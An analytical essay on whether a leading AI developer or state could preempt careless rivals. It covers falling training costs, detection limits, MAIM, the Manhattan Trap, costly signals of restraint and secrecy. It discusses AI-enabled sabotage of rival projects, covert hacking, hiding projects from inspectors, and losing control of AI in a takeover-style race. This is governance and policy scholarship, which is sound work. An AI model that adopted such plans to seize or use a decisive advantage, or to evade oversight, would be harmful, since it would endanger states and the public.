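Estimates of how fast it falls vary widely. One is about threefold a year, which roughly matches the eight-month halving time for computing needs given earlier. Another is about sixfold a year, and the highest run from 16-fold to 60-fold.

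The estimates differ partly because researchers measure ability differently. Testing how well a model predicts text captures improvements in model design and basic training methods, but misses the later training that teaches models to reason and use tools. Benchmark scores reflect that later training, but they also reflect any training aimed at the benchmarks, which makes cheap models look better than they are.

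Costs should fall faster for followers than for a developer at the frontier. The frontier developer has to find methods that nobody has tried, while a developer trying to match last year's best model can copy that model's methods and distill from stronger models. A leader worried about followers needs the followers' rate, which is a reason to take the higher estimates of the decline seriously. But that rate depends partly on somebody continuing to build stronger models to copy, so costs would probably fall more slowly if the leader stopped everyone's training, including its own.

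Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train today. If the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, it will be $1 billion/*rᵗ* after *t* years. The table shows what training the same model would require three years later, assuming that a chip costs $2 an hour to use and draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, and that training lasts 100 days.

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after three years | Chips needed | Electric power |
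|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | 208,000 | 290 megawatts |
| 3 times | $37 million | 7,700 | 11 megawatts |
| 6 times | $4.6 million | 960 | 1.4 megawatts |
| 16 times | $0.24 million | 51 | 0.07 megawatts |

If the cost fell 60-fold each year, it would be below $5,000 after three years, which is a good reason to doubt that such a rate could last that long. The table also covers only the final training run. A follower would have to pay for staff, data and failed experiments as well, so the real cost would be higher in every row.

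Even the slowest decline makes detection much harder. A site drawing 290 megawatts needs large buildings, cooling equipment and its own connection to the grid, all of which a satellite can see. At 11 megawatts the project looks like many ordinary data centers, and 51 chips would fit in a few cabinets in an office. A developer could also rent chips in another country under a false name. Spies and inspectors would then have to find out what each group of chips was computing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's technical governance team, similarly argues that governments can probably see and sabotage one another's projects fairly well while frontier training requires many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change.

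More projects also give the leader more chances to fail. Suppose five organizations can afford the $1 billion model, and every tenfold fall in cost lets ten times as many afford it. After three years, 135 organizations could build the model if the cost fell threefold a year, and about 1,080 if it fell sixfold. If the leader has a 99 percent chance of stopping any one of them, independently of the others, it has a 95 percent chance of stopping all five. Its chance of stopping all 135 is 26 percent, and for all 1,080 it is about one in 50,000. Most of these organizations would never try to build the model, but the leader wouldn't know in advance which ones would.

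### What published weights make irreversible

These costs apply to a follower that has to train its own model. Once a developer has published the weights of a dangerous model, everyone else needs only a copy and enough chips to run it. A two-terabyte model fits on a portable drive. Bombing the data center where the developer trained the model would not destroy copies elsewhere, so the leader would have to act before publication, perhaps without warning.

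After a very large model is published, the leading project could still try to control chips, since running the model takes many of them and buying that many may reveal a follower. But developers can use the published model to train smaller ones that need fewer chips. If dangerous abilities reach consumer graphics cards within a year, as Epoch AI's estimate for general ability suggests, chip control would soon have to cover home computers.

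Publishing a model that isn't yet dangerous also matters, because a careless follower that starts from a good open model only has to make the remaining improvements. If the published model already has most of the abilities the leader fears, the leader may have far more potential followers than it counted, including groups that have never trained a large model.

### One act or lasting suppression

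Because followers keep their knowledge after a successful strike, it only delays them, and the leader has to strike again when they recover.

Suppose the first careless follower is six months from a dangerous system, society needs ten years to build its defenses, and each strike sets all followers back by 18 months. The leader would need seven strikes, the last of them nine years after the first. If training costs kept falling threefold a year, a system that cost $1 billion to train at the time of the first strike would cost about $51,000 by the last. There would be far more targets, and it would be hard to delay projects by 18 months if they needed only a few chips.

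Yudkowsky's example of burning all GPUs would gain more time, since chip factories are hard to replace. The effect would last only while somebody kept the factories closed or controlled what they made. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, so guarding them is much easier than raiding every AI project and is probably the most practical form of lasting suppression.

This method also becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because the same work then takes fewer chips. The inspectors in Plan A might fail to trace 1.5 percent of the world's chips. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after about four years those hidden chips could do what all the world's chips could do at the start. (Plan A estimates that they would take more than a decade to become decisive, which is a higher bar because everyone else would be advancing too.) To prevent these efficiency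 gains, the leader would have to police scientists as well as data centers and suppress research on algorithms, much of which needs only a modest computer.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a "US National Project" scenario, based on stories by Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, in which the American government races to build advanced AI and establishes unilateral control over AI development worldwide. To succeed, it would have to stay ahead of other countries, keep its AI aligned and out of terrorists' hands, and avoid a war. It would also have to turn its lead in AI into a decisive advantage and prevent its own officials from using that advantage to seize power.

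MIRI's team rates the risk of misuse in this scenario as low, because one state would keep dangerous AI from everyone else. It rates the risks of war, losing control of the AI, and locking in a harmful regime as high, and considers the plan unacceptably dangerous. The team lists how such a project would achieve a decisive advantage as a research question it wants answered, so anyone who proposes preemption on this scale is relying on a step that nobody has worked out.

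The team would rather have governments jointly build, and eventually use, an "off switch", meaning the technical and legal means to halt AI development everywhere. It thinks such a halt might have to last decades. Monitoring would have to grow stricter under a halt too, because costs would keep falling, but most governments would be helping with it instead of hiding from it.

### Acting early and acting late

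A leader that acts as soon as it is ahead has only a few rivals to target, but its AI may be hardly better than theirs. If it waits, it may become much stronger, but more developers will be able to build the dangerous system, and rivals that expect an attack will use the time to hide and spread out their work.

Waiting improves the leader's chance of stopping every target only if its failure rate per target falls faster than the number of targets grows. The table uses invented inputs. It starts with three targets and a 20 percent chance of failing against each, and the number of targets triples every year.

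| Years of waiting | Targets | Chance of stopping all if the failure rate halves each year | Chance of stopping all if it falls tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 51% | 51% |
| 1 | 9 | 39% | 83% |
| 2 | 27 | 25% | 95% |
| 3 | 81 | 13% | 98% |

A slow takeoff with followers close behind probably resembles the column in which the failure rate halves. The leader's chance of success is then highest at the beginning, when it is only slightly better than even. A very fast takeoff could look more like the other column, with all the improvement coming within weeks, before any new targets appear. But the leader would then be using an AI it had barely had time to test. Coercing a nuclear-armed state is not easy for the leader in either column.

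Falling costs also set a rough limit on how long suppression can work. Suppose inspectors can reliably find any training run that costs at least $10 million. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would fall below that threshold after about 4.2 years if the cost falls threefold a year, 2.6 years if it falls sixfold, and 1.7 years if it falls sixteenfold. Better inspection would extend these periods, but publication or theft of the weights could end suppression at once. A leader whose defenses need five to ten years would lose the ability to detect its followers' training runs before the defenses were ready, unless it could also slow the fall in cost.

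## How a preemptive posture changes what rivals do

A follower that expects the leader to use force has good reason to change its plans, and most of its options make the lead shorter or harder to use. The estimates so far mostly leave this out, because they assume that followers carry on as before while the leader decides what to do.

### The security dilemma

Political scientists call it a "security dilemma" when one state's efforts to make itself safer make other states less safe. The others respond, and everyone can end up worse off even though nobody wanted a war. Robert Jervis argued in a 1978 article that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defense and when nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Those preparations are hard to tell apart in AI. A model that can disable a careless project's computers can probably disable a power grid too, and the follower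 has only the leader's assurance about which it will do.

Suppose a follower needs 12 months to build a dangerous system and the leader needs nine months to prepare a way to stop it, so the leader has three months to spare. The table shows what could happen if the follower learns of the plan. The inputs are invented, but the rows on racing and allying use Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of computing power.

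| Follower's response | Example | Effect on the leader's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Race | It doubles its chips | The follower needs 8.5 months instead of 12 |
| Steal | It raises the monthly risk of theft from 2 to 5 percent | The chance of keeping the weights secure for nine months falls from 83 to 63 percent |
| Hide | It moves half its chips to secret sites | A strike on every known site leaves half the project running |
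| Ally | It pools its chips with two equal followers | The followers need 6.9 months instead of 12 |
| Attack first | Its sabotage costs the leader four months of work | The leader needs 13 months instead of nine |

If the follower doubled its chips, it would finish before the leader is ready. It couldn't do that overnight, but the leader's threat could lead a previously careful follower to stop its safety research the same day and move those people and chips to capability research.

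The Soviet Union reacted to the American atomic bomb in several of these ways at once. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee to build a Soviet bomb as fast as possible. It worked in secret and used information that spies had taken from the Manhattan Project. After Israel bombed the Osirak nuclear reactor near Baghdad in June 1981, Iraq began a secret program to enrich uranium. Inspectors found a much larger effort after the 1991 Gulf War than outsiders had suspected.

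A threat can also deter a rival. Debs and Monteiro's research suggests that a state may not start a program that it expects a stronger rival to detect and destroy. A small company with no government behind it might well give in to a threat. China has much less reason to give in, because it has nuclear weapons and its developers are only months behind.

### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that such a race defeats itself. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions held by people who want to race: the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this. On those assumptions, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might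 attack it before it was finished, with hacking, conventional weapons or even a few small nuclear ones, hoping that the war would stay limited.

Katzke and Futerman think a state could race without a serious risk of great-power war only under one of three conditions:

- Its rivals don't understand what superintelligence would mean. But then they aren't racing, and there is no reason to race them.
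- It can hide its progress. They consider this unlikely, because rivals can watch construction, energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
- Its rivals think they have a good enough chance of winning that an attack isn't worth the risk. This requires a close race, which leaves no lead to spend on safety.

If they are right, a large and visible lead protects the leader from being overtaken but makes it a more tempting target.

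Security against theft creates a similar problem. Rivals who can steal the leader's work can keep up and have less need to attack, so preventing theft may lead them to use force. Very strict security may also concentrate the work at a few sites, which are easier to destroy. A leader that secures its weights to lengthen its lead therefore also has to consider bombing and sabotage.

As evidence, Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the states that were behind regularly ended up fighting. This is weak support because players in a game don't risk their own cities.

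They then ask whether two states in this position could both hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They think superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. In their example, each side scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. (Their table fits the argument only if the second player's score comes first.)

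Let *q* be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is worth 10*q*, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better whenever *q* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. With these scores, even poor inspections could be enough to keep both sides from racing.

A preemptive posture changes the scores. If the follower expects that a leader racing alone would dominate it, holding back alone might be worth −10 to the follower instead of 0. The follower would then have to be 58 percent sure that the leader would hold back before doing so itself.

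The leader's choice also depends on how much it expects to gain by racing alone, and a project that trusts its AI may expect much more than 2. If it expects 9, it has to be at least 50 percent sure that the follower will hold back before it does the same. If it expects more than 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and trusting the follower isn't enough to stop it from racing. Katzke and Futerman would answer that even a perfectly controlled superintelligence could provoke a war, or give a few people at home enough power to end democracy. That is a fair reply, but a leader confident in its AI may not believe it.

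They are also optimistic about inspection. They argue that arms control works best when inspectors can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use and when the economy doesn't yet depend on it. They expect a superintelligence project to meet both conditions. But the companies nearest to building superintelligence in 2026 train their most capable models partly to sell them, and much of the same research serves both military and civilian purposes.

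### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang start from the same fears but expect them to restrain everyone. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that no great power would let a rival get far ahead, because the rival could use superintelligence to dominate the others or could destroy them by losing control of it. States would therefore sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance, by secretly degrading its training runs or physically damaging its data centers. Since everyone would expect this, nobody would make such a bid. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

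TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* asks how America might respond if Beijing were ahead of American laboratories and close to self-improving AI. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks's introduction to the paper, argues that voluntary pauses by companies can't change governments' pursuit of military dominance through AI.

MAIM is preemption by followers against the leader. If it works, nobody gets a lead large enough to use.

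Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, replied that the threat to attack a rival's AI sites isn't credible. Mazarr restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that neither America nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for an attack. A state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could then prevent the attack, so the threat might encourage states to race to get there first.

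Poor intelligence can lead to strikes on rivals that aren't close to superintelligence. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is close, and that spies raise the alarm 90 percent of the time if it is and 10 percent of the time if it isn't. When they raise the alarm, the chance that the rival is close is only 32 percent (0.045/0.14), so about two out of three strikes prompted by these alarms would hit a project that wasn't close. These numbers are invented, but warnings of any rare event have this problem with false alarms.

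Mazarr also thinks MAIM gets the logic of the Cold War backward. Each nuclear power knew it could retaliate after an attack, so it could safely wait. Under MAIM, a state is safe only if it strikes before its rival finishes, so waiting is dangerous. This is a serious objection to preemption by anyone, including a leader with good intentions.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses the changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. Deterrence generally requires a clear line, a way to see whether a rival has crossed it, and a penalty that outweighs the gain. A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to define and observe than a bid for dominance, but states would have to enforce it much earlier, when the danger was less obvious.

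Rendall and colleagues support their doubts about strikes on a nuclear power by citing *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a 2025 essay by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney.

These objections apply more to open attacks than to secret ones. Governments regularly hack one another without going to war, and the victim might never trace a few corrupted training runs to an attacker. But a determined rival with good backups would probably lose only weeks, which is too little to deter it.

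### How likely an attack is

Published views on the chance of preventive war over AI vary widely. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his coauthors at the high end and RAND's Zachary Burdette and his colleagues at the low end. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash identified which variables push states toward a preventive attack and applied them to AGI. They considered three scenarios and concluded in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* that the probability of war is low.

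This is plausible because a leader would need to believe several uncertain things before attacking: that AGI would transform the balance of power, that the rival was about to get it, that a strike would stop the rival for long enough, and that nuclear retaliation was unlikely. Doubt about any one of these could prevent a war. The newsletter Import AI notes that if the risk depends on whether leaders believe in powerful AI, people who explain its importance to governments may be making an attack more likely.

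Burdette and Demelash also found that states would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Once a state has AGI, its leaders no longer have to guess what it can do, and they can use it to plan the attack. Followers therefore have some reason to worry more about the leader than the leader does about them. However, the finding is only about relative risk, and both probabilities could be low.

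### Reactions so far

American export controls on chips are the closest thing to a test of how a follower reacts when a leader tries to hold it back. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. The following month, the American government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China.

China put pressure on the United States in return and tried to reduce its dependence on American chips. In 2023 it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from the American memory-chip maker Micron, and it began requiring licenses to export the metals gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use. In May 2024 it created a state fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, for its chip industry. That December, one day after Washington tightened its controls again, Beijing banned exports of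 the two metals to the United States. It suspended the ban in late 2025 during a trade truce.

Chip shortages also give Chinese developers a reason to distill American models, since copying needs less computing power than independent research. But followers with plenty of chips would gain from copying too. China was already trying to make its own chips well before 2022, so the export controls probably sped up an existing policy.

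In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China objected to technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that hold back other countries' AI. But in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

None of this shows that China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see little of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they think China's public statements and actions don't clearly point to a race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of China's bid for superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organizations linked to the United States. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either. It has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell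 its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

According to Mazarr, most reports on official thinking in China suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. This would help explain why China hasn't reacted more strongly, since a follower has no reason to take desperate measures over a short lead that it doesn't expect to be decisive.

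American statements could change that. Katzke and Futerman point to an essay in which Dario Amodei hopes that democracies can use AI to achieve military superiority and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a warning. The fact that Amodei runs a private company would do little to reassure that official. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google DeepMind, as an extension of American state power. Rendall and colleagues warn that if talk of a race takes hold, China may feel it has to join one.

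### Demonstrating restraint

A leader could instead keep developing powerful AI while trying to convince its rivals that it won't use that AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint.

A promise not to attack proves little by itself, because a leader planning to attack would make the same promise. Patell and Guest therefore look at costly signals, which they classify by when the state bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what the state does later.

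| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the cost back if it keeps its promise | Assets held by a third party |

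The sunk and installment costs in this table are better for showing that a state will fight than that it won't. Suppose each side would lose 30 in a war, an aggressive leader would gain 100 from domination, and the leader can give up 10 to look peaceful. An aggressive leader would give up the 10, because it would then avoid the war and end up with 90. A peaceful leader would do the same, because losing 10 is better than losing 30. Both types of leader send the same signal, so the follower learns nothing from it.

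Tying hands works in Patell and Guest's model only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the value of domination, which is 100 in this example. Few public pledges carry a penalty that large, and AI could make even a large penalty seem trivial. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Their type shift problem is the risk that a country's leaders or aims will change. They think regular diplomacy can help a little with this second problem by giving rivals fresh evidence of the country's intentions.

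The United States could also offer "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it impossible for it to dominate its rivals. It could build AI without the abilities needed for domination, or AI that refused to use them even when ordered to. Either would be very hard. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and rivals would have to verify both that the known systems had these limits and that there were no secret systems. An AI without dangerous abilities might still help invent a new weapon, or help train a successor without the same limits.

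Patell and Guest suggest more ordinary measures for the near future. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. Lawmakers would have to draft such a rule carefully, because an AI attack could take an afternoon and involve no soldiers. A 2014 bill would not have covered such an attack, since it applied only to combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

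Their most ambitious ideas depend on technology that doesn't exist yet:

- **Escrow.** America could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them.
- **Active shields.** Some weapons could work only after an enemy had attacked. Their sensors would have to be very hard to fool, because their owner might want to fake an attack and the enemy might want to hide one.
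- **Automatic degradation.** A first strike could trigger the shutdown of important American systems, such as military data centers. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar structure, in which a complaint of serious violations would restore UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted otherwise.

Even imperfect reassurance could prevent an attack. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI can make domination possible, a 50 percent chance that America will get such an AI, and a 60 percent chance that America would then use it to dominate others. The combined chance of domination is 15 percent. If a preventive war would be a tenth as bad for the rival as being dominated, the rival prefers to attack when that chance is above 10 percent. If reassurance cut the last estimate to 30 percent, the combined chance would fall to 7.5 percent, and the rival would prefer to wait.

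However, restraint can conflict with preemption. Destroying one careless project needn't threaten a country's survival, so a leader could in principle promise not to dominate anyone and still keep that option. But a follower whose data centers were under attack might not be able to tell this from an attempt at domination. A weapon that works only after an enemy attack also can't be used to prevent an accident. The more convincingly a leader gives up the means of domination, the more likely it is to give up the means of preemption as well.

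Mazarr proposes that America and China formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress, while each watches the other closely, keeps up in AI, and makes its society harder to attack. He assumes that AI will advance gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one side can impose its will. Frelinger and Mueller likewise trace the danger to the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. In the game-theoretic study *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Root found that shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

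Mazarr wants America to hide and disperse some of its AI infrastructure so that a first strike would fail. That would make a strike less tempting, but it would also work against another part of his plan by making it harder for China to check what America was building.

### When reassurance fails

In a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja claim that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them". If they are right, a leader that uses its lead to reassure rivals loses time without gaining their trust. The delay could outlast the lead, since hardware that limits what an AI can do might take several years to develop, according to research that Patell and Guest cite, and the best Chinese models are months behind. Inspections could also reveal how the leader's AI works and shorten the lead further.

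Reassuring others is especially hard for a leader that fears losing an advantage it doesn't use. In one version of Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive leader expects a loss if it doesn't exploit its lead, because a rival may build its own AI and erase the advantage. If that loss is at least as large as the cost of war, and the penalty for breaking a promise is large enough, the aggressive leader would rather fight now than bind itself. Only a peaceful leader then makes the promise, so rivals can infer from it that the leader is peaceful. In the earlier example, the penalty would have to be at least 130, the value of domination plus the cost of war.

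A leading project may have a good reason to be reluctant to give up its chance to act, such as concern about the AI a careless follower might build. A rival could easily mistake this reluctance for a wish to dominate. The rival might still be right about the consequences, since the same act could both stop the follower and make the leader dominant.

A follower that no longer fears the leader has less reason to cut corners, but it can still be careless or misjudge its own system. So the leader would have to combine restraint with measures that reduce that danger directly, such as sharing its safety research or agreeing on inspections.

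In the Perry World House volume, Sarah Kreps argues for accelerating AGI development to get through the uncertain period faster, which she says could make relations more stable. Acceleration might help if the main danger were fear of the unknown, but it would leave less time to find out whether the AI was aligned.

### When secrecy changes the result

Followers can react only to what they know or suspect, so a leader that could hide both its capability and its plan until it acted would give them no new reason to race, steal or attack. Secrecy would also preserve the surprise that sabotage depends on.

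A short operation is easier to keep secret than a long one. Suppose a rival has a 10 percent chance each month of discovering the plan. The chance of keeping it secret is 81 percent over the two months needed to prepare a hacking tool in an earlier example, but only 15 percent over the 18 months needed to build a drone fleet. Katzke and Futerman are probably right that nobody can hide a national superintelligence project for years, but it would be much easier to hide a few months of unusually fast progress inside data centers that are already publicly known.

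A secret plan can't deter anyone. It suits a leader that has already decided to strike, but a leader that hopes a warning will deter its rivals has to show them what they would face. Rivals that discover a hidden plan will also distrust the leader's later promises. Even if no plan exists, they may assume the worst once they know the leader could hide one. Rendall and colleagues note that fear of a first strike can make states quick to act in a crisis even when the fear is unfounded.

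A leader that can't see how far a hidden project has progressed has to guess at L. It may wait too long, or attack a project that was years from producing anything dangerous. If the leader's own threats drove the project into hiding, those threats made it harder to estimate L, which is the estimate the leader most needs.
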